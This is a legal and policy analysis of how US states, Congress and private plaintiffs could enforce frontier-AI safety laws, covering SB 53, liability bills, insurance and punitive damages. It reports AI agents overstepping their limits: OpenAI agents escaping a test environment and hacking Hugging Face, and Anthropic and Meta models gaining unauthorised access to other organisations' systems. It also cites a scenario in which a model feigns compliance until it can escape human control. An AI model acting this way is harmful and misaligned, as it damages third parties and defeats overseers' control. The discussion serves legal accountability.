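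Suppose California sues a developer for $60 million over a missing framework, and a month later the US attorney general sues over the same violation and then settles for $2 million. California's paused case resumes if a court dismisses the federal one "without a binding resolution on the merits". But a settlement that a judge enters as a final judgment would probably count as a binding resolution, so California might recover nothing. Some federal priority makes sense, since 50 states shouldn't each collect $1 million for the same late report, but the rule would also let a federal administration protect a company by suing it and settling cheaply.

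An administration might not even have to sue. States would opt in "pursuant to the regulations" of the Commerce Department, but the department "may" write those regulations and wouldn't have to. If it never did, a state would have to convince a court that it could opt in anyway. Changing "may" to "shall" and adding a deadline would fix this. Even then, only the US attorney general could enforce emergency orders.

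### Enforcement since SB 53 took effect

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and as of early December no publicly reported suit had sought its penalties. The first accusation came in February, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for any model with strong hacking skills or only for one that could also work alone for long periods. A penalty case would have required a judge to interpret a document the defendant wrote, and ambiguous wording gives the developer a better chance of winning that argument.

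In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The California State Assembly analysis shows that this limit came from amendments to the bill, which narrowed some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover incidents in which models at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

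In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would have required a report of the Hugging Face hack within 72 hours because it covers any loss of control of a frontier model.

Fifteen states also demanded answers from OpenAI about the breach, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

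California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the investigation revealed dozens of incidents that SB 53's reporting rules had not.

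A low penalty per violation can cost a company far more than a high penalty for a single violation if a court counts many violations. The suit asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which is 1/400 of SB 53's maximum. The total would be only $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, and $3.5 million if it counted each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack. The main financial risk comes from the claim that OpenAI misled the public, because a court can count individual misleading communications. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

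The older laws also let the state seek remedies that SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state argues that the incident "was entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public.

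At a press conference, Bonta summed up the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That is close to SB 1047's duty of care, which has no equivalent in SB 53. The court will have to decide whether general business and nuisance law already contains such a duty. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's complaint about fairness, but a company can still be careless in handling a danger that other companies share.

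Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over harm linked to ChatGPT. Its claims include negligence, strict liability and deceptive trade practices, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Altman personally liable. At least eight states were suing the company over its chatbot by November, Boone reports. So far, the states have relied on laws that apply to every business, and none of these cases has needed a definition of critical harm.

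### Staff and technical expertise

To prove that a developer broke its framework, an attorney general may need people who can read test logs and tell whether a safety evaluation was serious. Little is publicly known about how many such people these offices employ. California sued 47 days after issuing its subpoena, which suggests that its office can move quickly. But OpenAI had already published a detailed account of the hack, and a company that disclosed less would be harder to investigate.

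Attorneys general can hire outside experts, but many of the best-qualified people work for the AI companies. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of attorneys general launched an AI task force "in conjunction with OpenAI and Microsoft", according to Crowell & Moring (2025). The two companies can explain the technology to officials, but they would have a conflict of interest in advising on whether to sue OpenAI.

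California also has to decide how detailed frameworks must be and how to sort urgent incident reports from minor ones. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists both among its open questions (Ziosi, 2026). Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed assessors for much of the technical work and create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. Developers' registration fees would pay only for running the register, so Congress would have to fund investigations and lawsuits separately.

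The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must start publishing annual reports under SB 53 on January 1, 2027, according to ZwillGen. The emergency office's report will give anonymised totals for critical safety incidents. Those totals won't include the Hugging Face hack under the state's reading of the threshold.

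## Suits by victims, employees and others

An attorney general can decide not to sue, and any penalty goes to the state, so victims, employees and campaign groups sometimes have to go to court themselves. The Trump administration is relying on such lawsuits to keep AI safe and argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

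### What a statute can do about private suits

A statute can create a private right of action, rule one out, or not mention one. Silence usually has the same effect as ruling one out, because courts now rarely find a right to sue that the legislature did not write into the statute. The US Supreme Court took that approach to federal statutes in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), and California's supreme court looks for clear evidence that legislators intended such a right.

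California's SB 53 rules out private suits for civil penalties by requiring that such cases be "brought only by the Attorney General", but it does not mention private suits for damages or injunctions. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, said more explicitly that nothing in it should "be construed to establish a private right of action". The amended law does not create one either. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that Illinois's SB 315 also has no private right of action.

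A clause like New York's affects only claims under the act. A family suing for negligence relies on judge-made law much older than the act. Courts do not assume that a legislature abolished such claims unless it did so clearly, as a bill like SB 3444 would.

### Using a broken statute to prove negligence

A victim who cannot sue under a safety statute may still be able to use it as evidence. In many states, breaking a safety law counts as proof of carelessness under a doctrine called negligence per se. A driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian cannot argue that running the light was reasonable, even though the traffic code gives the pedestrian no right to sue.

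California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was careless if:

1. the defendant broke a statute, ordinance or regulation;
2. the breach was a proximate cause of death or injury to a person or property;
3. the harm came from the kind of event that the law aims to prevent;
4. the victim belonged to the group that the law aims to protect.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to keep untested agents off the internet. An engineer connects one anyway, the agent shuts down a hospital's computers, and 60 patients die. SB 53 requires the developer to follow its framework, so the families could ask the court to presume negligence. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it acted as a sensible company trying to comply would have.

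The presumption is less useful when the developer has broken only a reporting duty. If the developer had reported an earlier near miss 20 days late, the families would have to show that a timely report would have prevented the deaths. A developer might also argue that SB 53 exists to inform officials and the public, not to protect patients. That argument is weak if the developer broke its duty to follow a framework, since the framework is meant to reduce the risk of mass casualties. It's stronger if the agent killed five people, because SB 53 is about events that kill or seriously injure more than 50.

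States also differ on how much a breach proves. New York courts generally treat the breach of a specific duty in a state statute as negligence in itself. In Illinois, such a breach is evidence of negligence, which a jury can weigh against other evidence.

The clauses on private suits probably don't prevent victims from using the laws to help define reasonable care, because the claim is still for negligence. California's consumer privacy law expressly prevents this kind of use by providing that nothing in it can "serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law". SB 53 has no such sentence. But in lawsuits over data breaches, courts have disagreed about whether victims can base negligence per se on federal laws that only agencies can enforce.

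### Victims under the AI LEAD Act and the ARCH Act

Under the AI LEAD Act, the US attorney general, a state attorney general, an individual or a class of individuals could sue a developer or deployer in federal court. An individual's legal representative could also sue, for example if the victim has died. Winning plaintiffs could recover reasonable lawyers' fees, whereas in most American lawsuits each side pays its own. The Senate Judiciary Committee's list of the bill's endorsements includes the American Association for Justice, which represents the lawyers who would bring many of these cases.

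The bill seems not to give companies a right to sue, probably by mistake. The section on developers' liability is headed "harm to business or consumer", and the definition of "claimant" includes corporations. But in the text from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the section that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the US Supreme Court held that "individual" in another federal statute meant a human being. If courts read this bill the same way, a resident who got frostbite in a blackout could sue, but the utility whose transformers burned out could not. Changing "individual" to "person" would fix this.

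The ARCH Act lets "any person" sue, which would normally include a company. The person must have suffered catastrophic harm "from a violation of §5", but that section only makes developers liable for harm and doesn't prohibit anything. A developer that released a model lawfully could therefore argue that it hadn't violated §5. A court would probably reject that argument because it would leave the act with no effect, but Tsalidis could rule it out by replacing "a violation of" with "for which a developer is liable under".

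Both texts allow class actions, but these would probably help less than they appear to, because courts seldom let people with serious injuries sue as a class when each person's medical history and losses are different. After a chemical attack, 300 victims would more likely bring separate suits before one judge, who would try a few first to help the parties estimate what the others were worth. A class action works better for large numbers of similar financial losses, such as a $400 fee that an AI agent wrongly charged to 50,000 customers.

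Most of the other bills don't give victims a new claim. SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act leave lawsuits to attorneys general, and the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026) builds on existing product liability claims. Rhode Island's S 358 was an exception, because it would have let injured bystanders sue.

### Two proposals about AI agents

Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports.

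The draft is meant to help third parties, such as a hospital that an agent breaks into while working for someone else. The headline on Trahan's release refers to harm caused by developers' "agents", so the draft might not cover a chatbot that only gave a poisoner a recipe, depending on how the draft defines an agent.

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who supported Rhode Island's bill, warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This is too broad for civil suits, because victims can already sue a careless developer for negligence. It is accurate if the developer and the user were both careful, and strict liability under the CLAIM Act would cover that case.

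The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, concerns hacking. Graham reported on October 1 that they had introduced it, but in his news release that day, Murphy referred only to announcing it. According to the release's headline, developers face "prison time" if they don't put safety first.

Accounts of the bill's standard differ. Roll Call, which covered Hawley's plans before the announcement, reported that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds like negligence. Suppose a developer believes that its test environment is sealed off from the internet, but an agent breaks into a bank through an open connection that a routine check would have found. The bank would probably win under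 a negligence standard, because the developer was careless, and lose under a recklessness standard, because the developer didn't know about the danger.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, already lets some victims sue. A company can recover losses from a hacker if, for example, the losses total at least $5,000 in a year. But the act requires intent or knowledge, and it bars civil claims under it for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. If the new bill covers carelessness by developers, it must override that exclusion. Otherwise developers will rely on it, and a company in Hugging Face's position would have to sue under state law.

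Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability at the September hearing. According to Roll Call, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already hold AI companies accountable. Only tort law would help a private victim, because nobody but the Federal Trade Commission can sue under the federal ban. Ohm also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

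### Employees who report a danger

SB 53 creates one private right of action, for employees. A developer can't punish certain employees for reporting that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report. The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

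Suppose a safety tester finds that a model helps with nerve agents, tells the attorney general, and loses her job a month later. If she sues, she must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask for an injunction while the case continues, and the court can order the developer to pay her lawyers if she wins.

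This right covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who reads an alarming email about the model isn't covered, and neither is a freelance tester. California's general whistleblower law protects the accountant if she reports a suspected violation of the law, but releasing a dangerous model may be legal. New York's general whistleblower statute is broader, because it covers contractors as well as employees and applies to substantial dangers to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law.

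SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also limits employees' right to sue. If a tester thinks a model could kill 30 people but not more than 50, SB 53 doesn't protect a report about that danger alone. It would be better to protect reports about smaller dangers too, since an employee who notices a problem often can't tell how many people it might hurt.

SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who gives documents to a victim's lawyer or a journalist, so victims may find it harder to learn what went wrong inside a company. The lawyer can still question the employee under oath once a lawsuit reaches the stage for taking testimony.

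Federal lawmakers have also proposed protections for employees. Trahan and Obernolte's June discussion draft would have turned the leading state protections against retaliation into national standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from May 2025, would also cover contractors and stop companies from using employment contracts to send these disputes to arbitration.

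### Arbitration clauses

Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and give up the right to join a class action. Those terms don't normally bind a stranger whom an AI agent injures. They matter more to paying customers, such as a clinic whose agent deletes its patients' records.

The ARCH Act, a template for state laws, would override arbitration clauses, but the Federal Arbitration Act takes priority over state law. In *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012), the US Supreme Court rejected a West Virginia rule that kept certain injury and death claims against nursing homes out of arbitration. The ARCH Act's override would probably fail for the same reason wherever the federal act applied.

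Congress can make exceptions to its own arbitration law, so the AI LEAD Act has a better chance of overriding arbitration clauses. It voids any contract term that waives a right or "proscribes any forum or procedure". That seems to cover arbitration clauses, since they keep customers out of court, but the bill never uses the word "arbitration". In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause even though the federal consumer law at issue banned waivers of customers' rights and referred to a "right to sue". The Court wanted a clearer instruction from Congress, which adding the word "arbitration" to the bill would provide.

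### Getting hold of the developer's records

Victims may not know that an AI system was involved. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, warns that "proof, or even recognition" that an AI system led to a harm can be hard to get. Its examples include discrimination in hiring and lending, but the same problem arises in a cyberattack if the attacker has deleted the logs.

The state disclosure laws help victims a little. A victim can compare a developer's published framework with what is publicly known about an incident to give a court a more specific account of what the developer did wrong. But developers can redact their frameworks, and SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law. A victim would have to get such a report from the developer during the lawsuit instead of from the state beforehand.

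The ARCH Act has no rule on evidence, although victims suing under it would still need records to prove causation. The Frontier AI Products Liability Act would help victims more because it would impose a duty to keep records. Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of the evaluation group Apollo Research, recommended at the September hearing that developers preserve agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This would help to reconstruct an attack.

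### Losses that are only financial

After a large disaster, many of the losses are purely financial. In 2015 a well at a gas storage site near Los Angeles began to leak. The leak lasted nearly four months and drove thousands of families from their homes. Local businesses sued the gas company for the trade they lost while their customers were away. California's supreme court rejected their claims in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. The court worried that allowing such claims would leave no clear limit on who could sue. For example, a florist can lose trade when a nearby office closes, and so can the florist's supplier.

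The AI LEAD Act would change this result for individuals, because its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". If an AI agent caused a regional blackout and 100,000 shopkeepers lost $5,000 each, the developer could face $500 million in claims, in addition to any claims for physical injuries. Courts could still refuse to compensate the most remote losses, because the developer's conduct or product must be a proximate cause of the harm.

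It's less clear whether the ARCH Act covers the shopkeepers. Its definition of catastrophic harm includes disruption of critical infrastructure, and a blackout harms them. But the act doesn't list lost trade among the harms a developer must pay for, so a developer would argue that the usual rule still applies.

### Time limits and defendants out of reach

Someone who suffers a physical injury has two years to sue for negligence in California and three in New York, although the period sometimes starts later if the victim couldn't have known about the injury or its cause. The ARCH Act allows six years from when the victim discovered the injury or should have. The AI LEAD Act allows four years from when the victim discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause.

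The AI LEAD Act's time limit is shorter than the ARCH Act's, but it can give victims longer to sue. Suppose contaminated water makes a woman ill in 2028, and in 2035 investigators find that an AI agent had tampered with the treatment plant. Her time to sue would have run out in 2034 under the ARCH Act, but she could sue until 2039 under the AI LEAD Act. The AI LEAD Act would give children even longer, because the time limit doesn't start running until they turn 18.

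The AI LEAD Act also applies to any suit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Developers would object that this makes them pay under rules that did not exist when they released their models. Congress can usually apply civil laws to past conduct if the wording is clear, as it is here.

A victim may also be unable to get compensation from the developer. The AI LEAD Act requires a foreign developer to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. If the developer is bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer can be liable in its place and can then try to recover the money from the developer. But the bill defines "deployer" broadly enough to include anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. Read literally, it could make a student whose AI agent damaged a library's computers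 liable for what the agent's bankrupt developer would have owed. A judge might be able to avoid that result because the bill provides that such a deployer "may" be liable, but limiting the rule to businesses would be safer.

| Barrier | AI LEAD Act | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue privately | Individuals, but probably not companies | Any person, if the total harm is large enough |
| Arbitration clauses | Void if a court finds the wording clear enough | Void under the act, but federal law probably prevails |
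| Developer's records | Courts can infer a defect from the kind of accident | No special rule |
| Purely financial loss | Covered | Unclear |
| Time to sue | Four years from discovering the harm and its cause | Six years from discovering the injury |
| Legal costs | Court can award lawyers' fees | No special rule |
| Harm that has not happened yet | No claim | No claim |

### The suit to stop frontier development

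Standing is the main obstacle for anyone who wants to sue to prevent a disaster. Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. Congress can't waive this requirement. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them recover damages over the flags, because the agency had not sent the others' reports to any business, and a risk of future harm was not enough for damages. A threatened injury can justify an injunction, but only if it's imminent.

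State courts set their own rules. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The main such law is the Unfair Competition Law, which California's attorney general used against OpenAI four days later.

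An attorney general can sue under that law without having lost anything. Since voters changed the law in 2004, private plaintiffs can sue only if they have suffered an injury and "lost money or property as a result of" the practice they are challenging. They therefore can't use it to sue over a risk of human extinction alone, however large.

Nonprofits can meet the requirement of lost money or property by pointing to the resources they diverted. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' group had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. California's supreme court held that diverting staff could count as lost money or property, provided the group was responding to a threat to its mission and the time wasn't spent on the lawsuit. Public Citizen could therefore try to show that its staff had put aside other work to deal with the dangers of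 these companies' models. It would need to connect that time to each defendant. Meta, for example, might argue that the group would have spent the same hours if Meta had never trained a model.

The same evidence might fail in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to oppose something it dislikes.

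If the nonprofits have standing, they must still show that frontier development is unlawful or unfair. The Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs base a claim on a breach of another statute, even one that gives them no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's supreme court allowed a claim based on a breach of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under that law. SB 53 reserves only its civil penalties for the attorney general, so someone who lost money because a developer ignored its own framework could try to base a similar claim on SB 53.

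That would not be enough to stop frontier development, which SB 53 allows. To win the order they want, the nonprofits will probably have to prove that the practice is unfair, which many California courts decide by weighing its harm against its usefulness. The leaders' warnings are strong evidence of the risk, but the companies will cite benefits in medicine and science. A judge could also decline to rule, because California courts sometimes refuse to use this law to settle complex questions of economic policy. The law would do little for people a model had already injured, because private plaintiffs can get injunctions and the return of money or property the defendant took from them, but not damages.

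## Public enforcement and private liability compared

Officials can act before a disaster, while victims have the strongest reason to sue after one. The economist Steven Shavell set out a way to choose between these approaches in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which a law journal published in 1984. Shavell compared liability, under which a company pays for harm it has caused, with safety rules that apply whether or not anyone has been hurt. The choice depends on four factors:

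1. whether the company or the government knows more about the risk;
2. whether the company could pay for the harm;
3. whether anyone would sue it;
4. what each system costs to run.

An attorney general can also sue after a disaster, so legislators have to decide separately when enforcement happens and who does it.

### The four factors and frontier developers

Liability works well when the company knows more than officials do, because the company can look for the cheapest way to prevent harm without officials having to identify it. A developer knows its model's training data, test results and customers far better than an attorney general does. But officials know some things the developer doesn't, such as intelligence about terrorists' weapons work and the contents of rival developers' confidential incident reports. The developer's knowledge is also limited because nobody yet knows how to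 make frontier models reliably safe.

Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that courts need more knowledge to apply negligence than strict liability, because negligence requires them to work out how much care would have been right.

A company that expects to escape a lawsuit has less reason to be careful. A lawsuit is likely after a nerve agent attack that kills 200 people, because lawyers would compete to represent the families. A developer is more likely to escape if the attackers deleted their logs, or if an AI agent took $40 from each of two million bank accounts and no customer found it worth suing. Shavell's remedy is to raise the damages. If a company will pay for harm *h* with probability *q*, damages of *h*/*q* restore its incentive, so a one-in-four chance of paying for a $10 million harm calls for damages of $40 million. This doesn't work for the largest disasters,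 because raising damages from $200 billion to $800 billion adds no incentive for a company that can't pay the first amount.

Liability is expensive to administer. Shavell cites estimates that the system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. That figure is an average, and the cost could be lower if 500 victims of the same attack shared experts and evidence. Disaster lawsuits also cost nothing in years without a disaster, while inspectors must be paid every year. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so inspecting them all would be cheaper than inspecting a city's restaurants.

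Shavell concluded that liability works well for ordinary accidents, but that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct rules. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Officials set imperfect rules because they lack information, and liability deters companies less when they expect to avoid being sued or can't pay damages.

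Scholars of AI law disagree about whether public enforcement or private liability should play the larger role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Liability does this only to the extent that developers can pay damages.

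### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $0.5 billion would halve that chance.

- Society's expected loss falls from 1% × $200 billion = $2 billion to $1 billion, a gain of $1 billion.
- The developer's expected payment falls from 1% × $20 billion = $0.2 billion to $0.1 billion, a saving of $0.1 billion.

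The safeguard is worth twice its cost to society, but buying it would leave the developer $0.4 billion worse off. Economists call such a developer judgment-proof, because it can't pay the full damages a court could award. If a safeguard costs *c* and lowers the probability of disaster by *r*, a strictly liable developer with assets *A* gains from buying it only if

*r* × *A* > *c*.

In this example, *A* would have to be more than $100 billion.

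Negligence works slightly better here than strict liability, provided a court would consider it careless to omit the safeguard. A developer that bought the safeguard would then owe nothing after a disaster, so it would save the whole $0.2 billion and need only $50 billion in assets for the purchase to pay off. This is an exception to the usual argument that strict liability gives developers more reason to be careful.

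According to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a $20 billion bill, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but many of the startups plausibly could not. Trout's figures are out of date for Anthropic, which was then valued at about $60 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that it now has $131 billion on hand. By the formula above, the $500 million safeguard would save Anthropic $655 million, so damages alone would be enough to justify buying it.

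However, Anthropic hasn't set that money aside for victims. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If a disaster drove its customers away, victims might have to compete with its suppliers for what was left. With a bigger disaster, Anthropic would also again save far less from a safeguard than society would gain. If the same safeguard cut the chance of a $2 trillion disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, society would gain $2 billion and Anthropic would save $131 million.

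The formula counts only what victims could collect. Shareholders of a bankrupt developer would also lose its future profits, which may worry them more than damages do. But a disaster could destroy those profits without any lawsuit, so liability adds little to that worry. Trout concludes that other pressures, including the race for market share and the benefit rivals get from one company's safety research, distort developers' decisions more than an inability to pay damages does.

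### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require developers to buy insurance. An insurer that inspected the developer and priced the risk accurately would charge less once the safeguard was in place. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, even by combining several policies. Added to the developer's own $20 billion, that would raise its saving from the safeguard to 0.5% × $40 billion = $0.2 billion, less than half the safeguard's cost. The developer would need more than $80 billion of cover for the safeguard to save it more than it costs.

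If the insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it will charge them the same premium. Insurance can then make harm more likely, because a developer with full cover for a $15 billion disaster has little financial reason to prevent it. Shavell notes that policies in such cases usually cover only part of the loss, which leaves the customer with some incentive to prevent it.

Insurers are cutting back their coverage of AI risks. Trout considers it "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which make up much of what the bills define as critical harm. By August 2026, insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks more generally, according to Jergler (2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). In November, Lucas (2026, *Why your clients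 probably aren’t covered for AI*) described such exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies.

Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Its insurance didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026), and the settlement was under 1 percent of the harm in the example.

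A law that simply required "liability insurance" might therefore lead developers to buy policies that exclude catastrophes. Trout proposes a requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages developers to form a specialist insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Each developer would then have a reason to monitor the others, because they would all share the losses from one company's disaster. Trout would not let a developer insure itself solely through its own subsidiary, because the risk would stay inside the company.

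Trout works for an AI insurance business and so has an interest in compulsory insurance, but Weil favours it too. In Weil's version, the required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Critics point to insurers in other industries that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Policy limits also leave insurers with no financial reason to make the worst disasters smaller, because an insurer that pays at most $20 billion loses the same amount whether the disaster costs $20 billion or $200 billion.

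### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil would use punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish or deter, to make developers pay for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

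Suppose the flaw that could cause the $200 billion disaster also has a 10 percent chance of causing a smaller accident, in which an agent does $50 million of damage to one hospital's network. The safeguard would halve that chance too. The developer's assets leave $180 billion of the disaster unpaid, which at a 1 percent chance of disaster is an expected loss of $1.8 billion. To make the developer bear this loss, a court would add $1.8 billion ÷ 10% = $18 billion to the hospital's damages. The safeguard would then save the developer about $1 billion, which matches the gain to society.

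If the small accident were only 5 percent likely, the award would have to be $36 billion, and the developer couldn't pay that either. The method therefore works only for disasters with related small accidents that are much more likely. Weil concedes this in a post for the Institute for Law & AI and describes the worst case in Noema. A model that understood its situation might serve users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control, so there would be no small accident to punish.

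A developer might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one, for example by keeping its agents away from hospitals. A court could account for this by basing the award on how much the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the large one.

The Constitution may be a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. The hospital's award would be 360 times its compensation. At nine times, it would be $450 million, and the safeguard would save the developer only another $22.5 million. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But a jury would still have to estimate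 the chance of a disaster that has never happened. An expert who estimated one in 10,000 instead of one in 100 would calculate an award of $180 million instead of $18 billion.

### Rules enforced before harm

Officials can enforce a safety rule while the developer still has money. The safeguard would cost the developer a net $0.4 billion, so if officials have a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, the penalty must exceed $0.8 billion to deter it. A developer with $20 billion could pay that. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be enough only if a court counted more than 800 violations. An order to keep the model off the market doesn't depend on the developer's wealth.

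The weakness of this approach is that officials have to know that the safeguard exists and works. If they require the wrong one, the developer wastes $0.5 billion and the danger remains.

| Remedy in the example | What the safeguard saves the developer | Enough to justify $0.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Damages under strict liability | $0.1 billion | No |
| Damages under negligence | $0.2 billion | No |
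| Strict liability with $20 billion of accurately priced insurance | $0.2 billion | No |
| Strict liability with an $18 billion award for a near miss | $1 billion | Yes |
| Strict liability with a $1 billion penalty and a 50% chance of detection | $0.6 billion | Yes |

Shavell lists other responses to the problem. A legislature could require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, but the $100 billion needed here would leave frontier AI to a few giant companies. The legislature could also make a parent company liable for a subsidiary it controls, or make reckless conduct a crime, since an executive can go to prison even if the company has no money.

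### Biometric privacy in Illinois and Texas

Illinois and Texas have similar laws on companies' use of fingerprints, face scans and other biometric data, but only Illinois lets individuals sue. Under its 2008 act, they can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In Texas the attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Claims Journal's *Meta to Pay $1.4B to Settle Texas Facial Recognition Data Lawsuit* (2024).

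Illinois has had far more cases than Texas. Harger (2023), in *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, searched a legal database in November 2022 and found 677 Illinois cases, including some duplicates. Texas had filed two by then, against Meta and Google, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Biometric Privacy Trends in the United States*.

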